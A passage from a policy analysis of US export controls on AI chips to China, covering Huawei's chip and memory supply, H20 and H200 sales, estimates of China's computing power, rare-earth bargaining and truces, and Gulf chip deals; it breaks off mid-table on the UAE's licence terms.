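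Some of Huawei's supply may not have come from SMIC. An intermediary can order dies from TSMC without disclosing that they are for Huawei. In *Moolenaar* (2025), the chairman of the House Select Committee on China says the available evidence suggests that Huawei's flagship chip came from Taiwan and South Korea. Design & Reuse's *China's AI Chip Ambitions Limited by HBM Memory Supply, Notes Report* attributes Huawei's capacity for 805,000 910Cs a year to SMIC and to TSMC dies that Huawei stockpiled before the United States cut it off. If so, the 904,000 figure overstates what China can make for itself, and the stockpiled dies will run out.

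### High-bandwidth memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the worst bottleneck. Before the December 2024 controls on it, Chinese firms bought about 11.4 million stacks from Samsung. SemiAnalysis estimated that China's stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million Huawei 910C chips and would run out by the end of 2025, according to the news site The Decoder. The stockpile seems to have lasted longer, since Epoch AI still includes stockpiled memory in Huawei's supply for 2026.

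ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest maker of ordinary memory, is supposed to replace the imports. SemiAnalysis expected it to produce 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. That forecast now looks much too high. At the end of October 2026, CXMT was still preparing for limited production of HBM3E, the type that earns most of the industry's HBM revenue. Only 20 to 30% of its output was usable, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, according to The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*.

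HBM is difficult to make partly because it stacks many memory chips on top of one another, and one bad layer can ruin the stack. Suppose a stack has eight layers that work or fail independently. If each layer has a 95.6% chance of working, about 70% of stacks are good, but at 84%, only about 25% are. A modest improvement in each layer's success rate would therefore raise CXMT's output a lot, and its low yield doesn't mean that it is decades behind. However, its HBM3E performs more like SK Hynix's previous generation, and Samsung is already selling HBM4.

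Because of the shortage, Chinese chipmakers pay several times the normal price for HBM from unofficial sellers, and Huawei, Cambricon and two others have raised their own prices by 20 to 50%. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, reported in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. Huawei was shipping its own brand of HBM but had not named the manufacturer.

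Estimates of Huawei's output in 2026 are therefore low. Feith reports that IFP put it at 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents (the B300 is an upgraded Blackwell chip), or 1 to 2% of the 6.89 million IFP estimated for American production. Epoch AI put it below 4% of Nvidia's output.

American officials have both underestimated and overestimated how many AI chips Huawei can make. In 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that China could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year (Zafar, *China's Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*). That limit is hard to reconcile with ChinaTalk's count of 1.25 million Ascends since early 2024 unless most of the dies came from abroad. The White House decision to allow H200 sales reportedly relied on an estimate that Huawei could make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026. The top of IFP's range is only about 830,000 910Cs, even if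 a B300 equals four H100s.

### Why Beijing turned away chips that Washington allowed

Washington let Nvidia resume H20 sales to China in July 2025 and allowed H200 sales that December, but Beijing restricted imports of both. Chinese officials summoned Nvidia over alleged tracking and remote-control risks in the H20 (The Star, *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China*, 2026). In January 2026 Wei Shaojun, vice-president of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, advised companies to be cautious about ordering H200s and questioned Washington's "true strategic intent".

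In July, Chinese officials reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training but should favour Chinese processors for inference. This division is technically odd, because inference depends on fast memory, which China is short of. It makes more sense as industrial policy, because the H200 is hard to replace for training, partly due to Nvidia's software, and inference can give Chinese chip designers a large, steady market.

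The first approved H200s arrived in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that American licences allowed each buyer up to 100,000, but most had to stay outside mainland China. By early November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, and several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*.

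These events are a good test of a forecast by Erich Grunewald, who co-wrote the CNAS smuggling estimate. Before the summer of 2026, he expected China to acquire about 320,000 B300-equivalents during the year, with a 90% interval of 150,000 to 600,000. He expected about 60% to be legal H200s, a quarter to be Huawei chips, and the rest to be smuggled chips or Ascends that foundries outside China made for proxies. A B300 is equivalent to roughly 2.5 to 4 H200s, depending on the number format, so the H200 share of 192,000 B300-equivalents would be roughly 480,000 to 770,000 H200s.

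In July, Kessler told a House committee that exports of H200s to China had been "minimal", according to The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). If the Hong Kong figure is right, the number that left Nvidia later in the year was still close to the forecast. But if "several" companies means as many as eight, the approved deliveries come to at most 80,000 H200s, or 20,000 to 32,000 B300-equivalents. If everything else went as Grunewald expected, China's total would be about 150,000 to 160,000, at the bottom of his interval. The forecast was roughly right about US supply but greatly overestimated how many chips Beijing would accept.

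The 600,000 figure comes from two anonymous people and fits poorly with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion in sales?* (2026). At $25,000 a chip, my illustrative assumption, that would be 96,000 chips.

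 Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of the stockpile as sales, or the stockpile is smaller than reported.

On 17 November Nvidia said it was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, gave no reason. There was still demand in China, where at the end of October sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier.

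Chinese companies want the chips badly enough to pay that price, but Washington bargains with Beijing, which values them less. An offer to sell H200s therefore wins less from the Chinese government than the market price suggests, and a threat to withhold them puts less pressure on it. Beijing still puts some value on H200s, or it would have refused them for training too. The Decoder reports that SemiAnalysis suspected China's lack of enthusiasm for the H20 was a tactic to get a stronger Blackwell chip. If so, the tactic had not worked by November 2026.

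Beijing now has a smuggling problem too, as some H200s have entered the mainland through intermediaries. If a trader can still buy at last year's price and sell for three times as much, Chinese customs would have to intercept two thirds of shipments to remove the profit, ignoring penalties. Chinese companies are also looking for legal ways around the shortage. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have reportedly ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a weaker Nvidia card that American rules allow, for over $35 billion.

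### China's computing power at the end of 2025

ChinaTalk added up every route by which Chinese companies get computing power:

| Route | Median, in H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign makers | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 32% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 16% |
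| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 36% |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | 100% |

Using Epoch AI's higher median for smuggling would raise the total to about 3 million, and using the lowest rental estimate would cut it to about 2.5 million. The legal row understates what China can do with its chips, because almost half of them are H20s (1.5 million), which are stronger in memory than in arithmetic. The row for Chinese-designed chips probably overstates their capability, because nobody has independently confirmed that they reach their rated speeds.

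China had access to roughly 14% of the world's stock of about 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies legally owned just over 5%, excluding smuggled and rented chips, and finds that this share has fallen over time.

For a second estimate, ChinaTalk counted workloads instead of chips. It estimated that Chinese chatbots, business software, recommendation systems and other services need 237,000 H100-equivalents running all the time. Chips that serve users sit idle between requests, so it assumed 55% utilization, which raised the number to 431,000. Adding 128,000 for training gives about 558,000, the fewest chips that could do the work. It then assumed that only 20% of all the chips China has bought are working at any moment, since others are in transit, in reserve or between training runs. This raised the estimate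 to 2.8 million.

The match with the supply estimate depends heavily on the assumption about idle chips. The workloads support only 558,000, and that assumption multiplies the figure by five. At 10% use the answer would be 5.6 million, and at 30% 1.9 million. A reader of the supply estimate pointed out what may be a better check, a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If that counts 16-bit operations, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, fairly close to the 1.8 million total for ChinaTalk's three routes for chips inside China.

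American-designed chips still supplied about two thirds of the total. If the November 2026 rule ended every foreign lease, Huawei would need roughly 1.5 to 2.5 years to replace the lost computing power, even if it produced chips at the top of IFP's range for 2026.

### Do the controls speed up self-sufficiency?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, long argued that keeping American chipmakers out of China helps their Chinese competitors. Good evidence supports this. When the H20 was legal, Chinese companies bought 1.5 million of them, even though Huawei's Ascend chips were already on sale. With Nvidia mostly absent, Cambricon's revenue more than doubled in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (2026) describes SMIC's customers as a captive market and attributes most of SMIC's recovery to export controls. It also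 cites a Bloomberg Intelligence survey of 60 Chinese technology executives, whose firms planned to raise the local share of their AI chip spending from 30% to 46% within a year.

SMIC's results are weaker evidence than the other figures. Its co-chief executive said the surge in orders came mostly from chips other than processors, such as power-management parts. SMIC would probably have sold many of those anyway during a worldwide boom in data centres.

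The reply is that China would pursue self-sufficiency whatever Washington did. Ma (2026), in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, quotes industry observers who call the switch to domestic chips irreversible whether the United States tightens or relaxes its controls. The article appeared in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, and Beijing has reason to want Americans to believe this. The H200s in Hong Kong are stronger evidence, because turning them away was costly.

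Both sides may be right about different periods. The 2018 ZTE case suggests that earlier American pressure sped up China's push for its own chips. But Beijing kept up the push when Washington relaxed the controls, which suggests that selling China more chips now would not slow it much.

The effect also depends on what is in short supply. Controls on finished chips increase demand for Chinese ones, while controls on memory and chipmaking machines limit how many China can make. As long as memory is scarce, extra demand mostly raises prices. The profits can pay for new factories, so the controls on finished chips may speed up Chinese production more once CXMT solves its yield problem. Grunewald expects Chinese output to grow substantially in 2027 and 2028 for this reason.

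### When models need less computing power

A target state can also get by with fewer chips if its developers find cheaper ways to train models. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 a year. He is concerned with limits on training runs, but the same arithmetic weakens any fixed limit on computing power. If a model needs *N* chips today and the requirement falls by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years it needs

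$$\frac{N}{g^t}$$

A training run that takes three months on Tencent's cluster would take about 11 years on 750 H100s, the most that a Chinese company can now rent without a licence. If the compute needed to train an equally capable model falls threefold each year, then after three years 750 H100s could train one in about five months. At the fastest rate Barnett cites, after one year they could do it in about ten weeks.

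Some capable models already fit under the limit. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, disclosed that the training run for its V3 model took 2.788 million hours of H800 time. An H800 is about as fast as an H100 in arithmetic, so the run would take about 155 days on 750 H100s. ChinaTalk multiplies the figure by 1.5 because it suspects that Chinese companies understate their computing power, which would lengthen the run to just under eight months.

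How much this matters depends on what the control is for. If the United States mainly wants to stay ahead, it can still do so, because its developers can use the same savings on far more chips. If it wants to keep China from getting a particular capability, such as a model that can carry out cyberattacks, a fixed limit becomes less effective every year. BIS would have to keep lowering the limit, and each cut would require licences for more ordinary products, including graphics cards like the RTX Pro 5500.

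## How China bargains over the controls

Besides getting around American rules through smuggling, renting and home production, China can try to make Washington change them by causing trouble for the United States in another dispute and offering to stop. This tactic is called issue linkage, and China's main instrument has been its hold on rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets. Since April 2025 the two governments have traded concessions on export controls, tariffs and soybean orders in a series of short truces, and it is often hard to tell which American decisions resulted from China's bargaining.

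A numerical example shows why such swaps happen. Suppose a new American rule benefits Washington by 20 and harms Beijing by 40, in arbitrary units. Beijing responds with a mineral control that benefits Beijing by 15 and harms Washington by 60. Washington is now 40 worse off than before the first rule and Beijing is 25 worse off. Both gain if both withdraw, but neither ends up better off than before the first rule. A government that expects a swap may also issue a rule mainly to have something to withdraw.

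### What China can withhold

China mines about 60% of the rare earths used in magnets, refines 91% of them and makes 94% of permanent magnets, according to Freedom Bunker's *Pentagon Quietly Tells Contractors Chinese Minerals Are Still Welcome* (2026), which cites the bank ING and the International Energy Agency (IEA). The magnets go into products including car motors and missiles.

China's hold on other minerals varies. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) cites US Geological Survey estimates that China accounted for 99% of primary gallium production in 2025 but only 36% of mined antimony. China is also the largest producer of germanium. Chipmakers use gallium and germanium, and antimony has military uses.

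| What China can withhold | China's position | How soon it hurts | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare earths and magnets | 91% of refining, 94% of magnets | Weeks to months | Buyers pay for new suppliers |
| Gallium | 99% of primary production | Months | Users need little and can stockpile it |
| Antimony | 36% of mining | Many months | Other countries mine most of it |
| Farm purchases | Large buyer of soybeans | One harvest | Farmers find other customers |
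| Market access | Can bar named companies | At once, for those companies | Chinese customers lose the products |

The timings are rough judgements, because companies rarely publish their stocks. But a car factory with two months of magnets in stock has to stop two months after deliveries end, while a data centre that can't get new chips keeps running. If chip speed doubles every 1.43 years, the data centre's newest chips are still about 62% as fast as the best on sale after a year. China's pressure therefore works within one round of negotiations, while American pressure takes years.

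The United States also can't replace the magnets quickly. According to Freedom Bunker, the IEA estimates that magnet projects announced outside China would meet well below 20% of demand outside China even in 2035. In July 2026 Trump ordered the Pentagon to stop issuing routine waivers for Chinese minerals from 1 January 2027. The same article, citing Bloomberg, reports that by December Pentagon officials were privately telling contractors that waivers would still be available in urgent cases. Suppliers had warned that they could not deliver missiles, ammunition and engines without waivers.

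A dominant share of supply doesn't guarantee a concession, though. In December 2024 China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in retaliation for expanded American chip controls. The ban lasted almost a year, and Washington did not lift those controls. One reason may be that users need only small quantities of these materials. Small, valuable cargoes can also pass through third countries, as AI chips do on their way to China.

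China can grant or withhold farm purchases more easily, because it can buy soybeans elsewhere. These purchases matter to an American president mostly because of votes in farming states. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, said agricultural trade was relatively simple to advance compared with AI and chip controls (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). That makes it useful to leaders who need something to announce.

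Beijing can also target individual companies. In April 2025 it barred 11 American firms from trade with China and new investment there, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026). Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that it also banned exports of dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, to 16 American organisations. Such measures can badly hurt a company, but they put much less pressure on a government than a halt in magnet supplies.

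### The H20 ban and its reversal, April to August 2025

In April 2025 Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, and China put export controls on seven rare earths. That month the Commerce Department also began requiring licences for Nvidia's cut-down H20.

In June 2025, after talks in Geneva and London, China agreed to resume rare-earth exports and the United States agreed to end certain export curbs (Ticong, 2025, *Trump Declares Rare Earth Deal With China a 'GREAT' Win*). In July, Washington told Nvidia that it would license the H20 again, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from those sales.

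It is disputed whether the United States eased its control on the H20 in exchange for rare earths. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July that the H20 was part of the deal on magnets, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the H20 control as a negotiating chip that the United States had used in Geneva and London. These statements are somewhat more credible because American officials usually deny trading away security controls. But the officials also had a motive to claim a link, since getting magnets in return would make a retreat under lobbying from Nvidia look better.

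The revenue share suggests a different bargain, in which Trump sold Nvidia permission to export. He told reporters in August that he had asked Nvidia's Jensen Huang for 20% and settled for 15%. However, Washington had promised the licences before anyone mentioned a fee in public, so Trump may have conceded H20 sales to Beijing first and then charged Nvidia for them.

The United States gave up the H20 ban and got a share of the sales revenue, and perhaps part of the rare-earth deal. China got the right to buy the H20, but soon discouraged its companies from buying it.

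### Rare earths for the affiliates rule, autumn 2025

The next exchange is much better documented. On 30 September 2025 BIS published the Affiliates Rule to stop companies on the Entity List from buying through their subsidiaries. The rule applies the same restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed organisations, even if BIS has never named it.

BIS adds up listed companies' shares in a firm and follows ownership down a chain of companies (Federal Register, 2025). If one listed company owns 30% of a firm and another owns 25%, the firm is covered because together they own 55%. If a listed company owns half of firm B, and B owns half of firm C, then C is covered even though the listed company's stake in it is only a quarter. This would have made it much harder for a Chinese company on the Entity List to keep buying under another name.

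On 9 October China announced much wider rare-earth controls, which it meant to apply worldwide. They reached some goods made abroad with Chinese materials, much as the foreign direct product rule reaches chips made in Taiwan. Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Busan, South Korea, about three weeks later and agreed a truce. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists what each side promised, including these items:

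| China | United States |
|---|---|
| Suspend the October rare-earth controls | Suspend the Affiliates Rule for one year |
| Issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite | Cut tariffs on Chinese goods by 10 percentage points |
| Buy 12 million tonnes of soybeans by the end of 2025 and 25 million in each of the next three years | Keep higher "reciprocal" tariffs suspended until 10 November 2026 |
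| End its investigations of American chip companies | Suspend measures against Chinese shipping for one year |

The White House did not list any AI chip sales among the terms of the truce, and the limits on TPP and the controls on high-bandwidth memory did not change. Washington gave up the Affiliates Rule, which was about six weeks old, and Beijing's main concession was to shelve controls it had announced in October. Both measures were new, as in the example with arbitrary units, so the swap mostly returned the two countries to where they had been in September. It was still a real success for China, because the Affiliates Rule had closed a gap in the Entity List and the truce reopened it.

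The two sides describe China's half of the deal differently. The White House called the general licences a "de facto removal" of every control China had imposed since 2023. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a Washington think tank, disagrees. She told VOA that China's general licensing requirements remain and that it still bans exports to American military users (*China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*, 2026).

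*US-China-Handelsfrieden* (2026), a German article on the truce, cites a trade journal's finding that China exported a record 41,892 tonnes of magnets from January to August 2026 but sent only 9.6% of them (about 4,000 tonnes) to the United States, the lowest share in the series. Slow licensing could explain the low share, but so could faster growth in demand elsewhere or American buyers' loss of trust in the supply.

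BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule on 10 November 2025 in a document that, unusually, also scheduled its return a year later, so the rule would come back unless BIS acted again. This resembles delivering a concession in stages, since Beijing had to keep behaving well to keep it. It also makes the rule more durable than a repeal would have, because an American president who wants it back can let the suspension expire without issuing anything or taking the blame for a fresh escalation.

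### The H200 decision, December 2025

Less than six weeks after Busan, Trump approved sales of the H200, a far more powerful chip than the H20, in return for 25% of the revenue. He had first considered selling China a version of the newer Blackwell. Under the terms BIS published on 13 January 2026, it would review applications case by case, and a company could ship to China no more than half the volume it sold to American customers. CNAS estimated that this cap would allow about 900,000 H200s.

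The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government collects its 25% charge as an import duty. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and Nvidia could ship them directly to China. Instead, they go to the United States for inspection, and the government collects the duty before they leave for China. An opponent could still argue in court that the duty is in effect an export tax.

At an assumed price of $25,000 a chip, sales up to the cap would raise

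$$900{,}000 \times \$25{,}000 \times 0.25 \approx \$5.6 \text{ billion}$$

The actual revenue has been much smaller. Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales were $2.4 billion in the three months to 25 October, and a quarter of that is $600 million. Even the higher figure is a poor reason for a government that collects trillions of dollars a year to change a security policy, but $22.5 billion of sales would give Nvidia a very good reason to lobby for a change.

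Beijing made no known concession in return. It restricted imports of the H200, and most of the approved chips never reached the mainland. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that China forced the decision, since it would have been pressing for chips that it then largely turned away.

China could still have forced the US to allow H200 sales if it refused the H20 to get a better chip, as SemiAnalysis suspected. But refusing the H200 has not gotten China any Blackwell chips. According to The Straits Times' *Trump suggests US can sell Blackwell chips to China in future*, Nvidia also pushed for permission to sell Blackwells, and the administration never agreed.

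### Three summits and a shorter truce

In February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that Trump had imposed under emergency powers. The administration started a slower legal process to replace them. Until that process finished, Washington was much less able to raise tariffs quickly, which presumably made export controls more valuable as a threat.

Trump and Xi then met three times in seven months. In Beijing in May they set up a Board of Trade and a plan to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods from each side. In Washington in September they agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents, but the summit produced "no major breakthroughs", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In Shenzhen on 19 November they promised an action plan for "strategic stability". The Board of Trade had first met formally only six days earlier, by video, and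 the two sides had not announced when the tariff cuts would start.

The most useful result was an extension of the truce, which was due to expire on 10 November 2026. On 23 September, Bessent announced that it would run until 10 January 2027. He said China was meeting its soybean commitment but falling short on other farm goods (ChinaTechNews, *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10*, 2026).

The legal steps followed in early November. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the suspension of the Affiliates Rule through 10 January 2027 in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). Beijing then extended its pause on the rare-earth controls (Fitzgerald, *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*, 2026) and its suspensions of the measures against American companies. BIS gave no substantive reason for its decision. Crowell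 & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) describes the suspension as America's half of an exchange for rare earths, and the matching dates are good evidence for that.

The original truce was for a year, and the extension added two months. Two months is too short for a company to plan around when it is deciding whether to trust a Chinese magnet supplier or trade with a subsidiary of a blacklisted Chinese firm. These short terms fit Drezner's prediction that rivals exchange concessions that are small or easy to reverse. The two governments may prefer short terms because each can reopen the bargain soon if the other cheats.

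### Beijing's response to the November rule

BIS announced its rule on renting chips abroad on Monday 16 November, while Trump was preparing to leave for Shenzhen. The rule took effect on Thursday, the day the leaders met.

China's commerce ministry responded on the Tuesday that such American practices "deviate from the important consensus reached by the two heads of state" and that China would take countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). When the Commerce Department tightened other chip rules in June, the ministry had asked the United States to correct its "erroneous practices" but made no threats, according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026).

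The threat dropped out of public view at the summit. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that neither Trump's opening remarks nor China's official summary of the meeting mentioned chips. The leaders may have discussed them in private, and the White House had not yet published its account. Beijing's public silence suggests that it didn't want the summit's success to depend on a demand that Trump might refuse.

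A better test came a few days later. China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire on 27 November, so Beijing could have retaliated by letting it lapse. Instead, on 24 November, the ministry extended the suspension to 27 January 2027. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) explains that the ban on dual-use exports to American military users, which was never part of the suspension, remains in place.

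The suspension of the minerals ban now ends 17 days after the rest of the truce, so Beijing could let the rare-earth pause lapse on 10 January and still have the minerals ban available as a second step. Glaser reads the extension more simply, as roughly matching the tariff deal.

Beijing also held back the day after the extension, when Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods. The ministry asked for dialogue and reserved its right to respond.

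On 30 November China did impose a new control, on exports of advanced legged robots and related technology, which takes effect on 29 December. The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026) calls this tit-for-tat for American restrictions on foreign robots in July, and mentions the chip rule only as background. If this was the promised countermeasure, it was an indirect one. The ministry said the purpose was national security. The control requires licences for sales to any country, and it may hurt China's own robot makers more than American buyers. Unitree, one of the largest, earns over 40% of its revenue abroad, according to The Business Times' *China imposes export controls on certain robots and related technology* (2026).

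Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, argues that Beijing held back because Chinese officials saw that divisions within the American administration were driving the new curbs. In her view, they had more to gain by working on the president than by punishing him. A syndicated report carried by NDTV quotes her as saying that "Trump is Xi's best option". Reimposing the rare-earth controls would end the truce and bring back the Affiliates Rule. It would also give American buyers another reason to pay for magnets made outside China, which is the harm to China that Farrell and Newman would expect.

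Beijing has another reason to wait until it sees how many licences BIS grants. The November rule gives data centres that already serve Chinese companies until 17 February 2027 to get licences, so those companies had probably lost little in November.

### Are the controls bargaining chips?

The November rule is evidence against the view that Washington will trade any control if China offers enough. That view is the strong form of critics' complaint that the administration treats security rules as things to sell. An administration that wanted above all to please Beijing would not have published the rule three days before a summit, or let it take effect on the day of the summit. The rule was still in force in early December, even after China had made a concession of sorts by extending the minerals suspension.

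That evidence is weaker than it looks, because the rule was then just over two weeks old. Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule after about six weeks. The leaders were due to meet again in Miami in December, the truce was due to expire in January, and the grace period for data centres was due to end in February. If BIS grants many of those licences soon after a Chinese concession, the rule will have become a bargaining chip without being amended.

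Trump also put off tougher chip limits before Shenzhen, according to CNA, which cites American media. Asked about the disagreements among his officials, he said, "I don't think you want to insult China just before you get there". One measure still went ahead. Postponed measures don't appear in the regulations, so counting only published rules underestimates how much bargaining affects the controls.

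The core limits seem more durable. In two years of negotiation, the administration did not include the 4,800 TPP limit in any published deal, and it never let China buy Blackwells. It licensed exceptions for two older chips and suspended one recent rule. Washington seems to bargain over the less central parts of the controls, although the H200 was a big exception, since it is more powerful than the H100, which the original controls targeted.

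Trump's account of his policy has little to do with bargaining. In an interview with Fox News from Shenzhen, he said that Nvidia might sell Blackwells to China "in two years or three years", once Nvidia had something better, and that the Blackwells would be obsolete in another year. On 3 December EconoTimes' *Trump Says Two Forthcoming Nvidia Chips Will Surpass Blackwell* (2026) reported that he did not want China to have the next chips either.

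These remarks imply that China would get each chip after better ones have replaced it. Nvidia released the H200 in March 2024, and Trump approved its sale to China 21 months later. Blackwells reached customers in quantity in 2025, so selling them to China in late 2028 would mean a delay of more than three years. At the usual rate of progress, the best chip would by then be about 2.6 times as fast as today's best, and a year later about 4.3 times as fast.

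A moving delay reduces what either side can get from bargaining. Washington has told Beijing roughly how long it will have to wait for Blackwells, and if Beijing expects to be offered them anyway, it has less reason to make concessions for them now. But the promise isn't binding, and Trump's term ends in January 2029, shortly after the earliest date he gave.

### Chinese pressure and American commercial interests

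A control that Washington relaxes under Chinese pressure will probably return when the pressure eases or the truce fails. But if Washington relaxes it to help Nvidia, the company will fight to keep the sales whatever Beijing does. How long a relaxation lasts therefore depends partly on its cause, which is only sometimes clear from the public record.

| American decision | Evidence of Chinese pressure | Evidence of commercial interest | Likely cause |
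|---|---|---|---|
| H20 sales resumed, July 2025 | Followed the rare-earth deal; two cabinet members linked them | Nvidia lobbied and agreed to pay 15% | Both, in unknown proportions |
| Affiliates Rule suspended, November 2025 | Listed in the truce, with matching dates on both sides | Little, though exporters were spared some work | Chinese pressure |
| H200 sales allowed, December 2025 | Came soon after the truce, but China gave nothing known in return | Nvidia lobbied, and the government takes 25% | Mostly commercial |
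| Tougher limits postponed, November 2026 | Trump mentioned the coming summit | Nvidia would have lost sales too | Probably the summit |

The Affiliates Rule is the clearest case of China bargaining over a control, because no American company paid for the suspension and the two governments keep renewing their halves of the deal together. BIS expected the suspension to save exporters only 245 licence applications in a year. Checking who owns each customer would have been a larger burden, and some exporters surely complained about it. If China reimposes its rare-earth controls and the Affiliates Rule stays suspended, bargaining doesn't explain the suspension.

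The effects of Chinese pressure and Nvidia's lobbying on the H20 decision can't be separated, because both pushed in the same direction at the same time. Either might have been enough to get sales allowed again. The H200 decision is weak evidence that lobbying was enough, since Washington later allowed that stronger chip without any known concession from Beijing. But by then the administration also had a truce with China to protect.

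Commercial interests don't always win either. Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November, and Trump helped secure his return on the 23rd. In an interview that day, published in ChinaTechNews' *Donald Trump Claims Credit for Jensen Huang Returning as Nvidia CEO* (2026), Trump said "we have to protect our geniuses" and that Xi had praised Huang too. The rule against renting Nvidia's chips to Chinese companies still remained in force.

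The two causes also overlap, because Beijing influences how much American companies can earn in China. If it approves H200 imports, Nvidia gains revenue that it would lose under a new American ban. If it rejects them, Nvidia can tell Washington that only a better chip will sell. Either decision gives Nvidia a reason to lobby for looser controls, without China demanding anything from the American government.

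## Chip access deals with the Gulf states

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia also bargain with Washington over chips. They want a steady supply on agreed terms, and in return they offer money, military help and distance from China. Both have cheap energy and large state investment funds and want to become centres of AI computing. In July 2026 the UAE won broader access than any other Gulf state, but the approval for its main AI company, G42, expires on 6 April 2027.

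### From Chinese equipment to American chips

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, chairs G42. The company gave up its Huawei equipment and its stake in ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, in 2024, and Microsoft took a $1.5 billion minority stake in G42 and a seat on its board, according to CoinGape's *UAE's Top AI Firm G42 Considers Selling Majority Stake to US Companies*, which draws on Bloomberg.

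G42 made these changes before Washington had promised it large numbers of chips. It could buy Huawei equipment again, so Microsoft's stake was probably the more lasting change. The stake gave an American company an inside view of G42's decisions and a financial interest in its chip supply. Talal Al Kaissi, who runs G42's cloud subsidiary Core42, said Microsoft and the US government had also helped shape its security scheme, according to The National's *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (2026).

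When President Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the United States and the UAE announced a technology partnership. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a planned 5-gigawatt (GW) campus, with G42 leading a consortium of American partners. The first phase is a 1 GW data centre called Stargate UAE, which G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. In return, the UAE promised to protect the technology and make matching investments in American AI infrastructure. It has also pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States.

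The campus's electricity supply gives a rough idea of how many chips it could hold. Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, expects about 6,000 B300s to need 14 megawatts, or 2.3 kilowatts each. At that rate, the first phase would hold about 430,000 B300s and the full campus 2.1 million. If each B300 has the computing power of 2.5 to 4 H100s, the full campus would have two to three times the computing power that ChinaTalk estimated for all Chinese companies at the end of 2025.

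The first approvals were far smaller. In 2025 Washington cleared G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its* (2026). A GB300 is a B300 paired with an Nvidia general-purpose processor. That many chips would need about 82 MW, or 8% of the first phase. In May 2026, a year after the framework, the UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, announced that the first Nvidia chips had arrived.

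### The July 2026 rule

Two months later BIS moved the UAE from Country Groups D:3 and D:4 of the export regulations to A:5. Groups D:3 and D:4 list countries that raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons and about missiles, while A:5 includes close allies such as South Korea. The rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), took effect on 10 July.

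On its own, this move would have let every buyer in the country get AI chips without a licence, because BIS does not enforce its chip licence requirement in A:5 countries. To keep the requirement, BIS named the UAE in its chip rules. A private company in Dubai therefore still needs a licence for chips that a company in Seoul can buy without one, unless BIS has approved the Dubai company.

| Recipient in the UAE | Access to advanced chips | Expiry |
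|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence needed | None |
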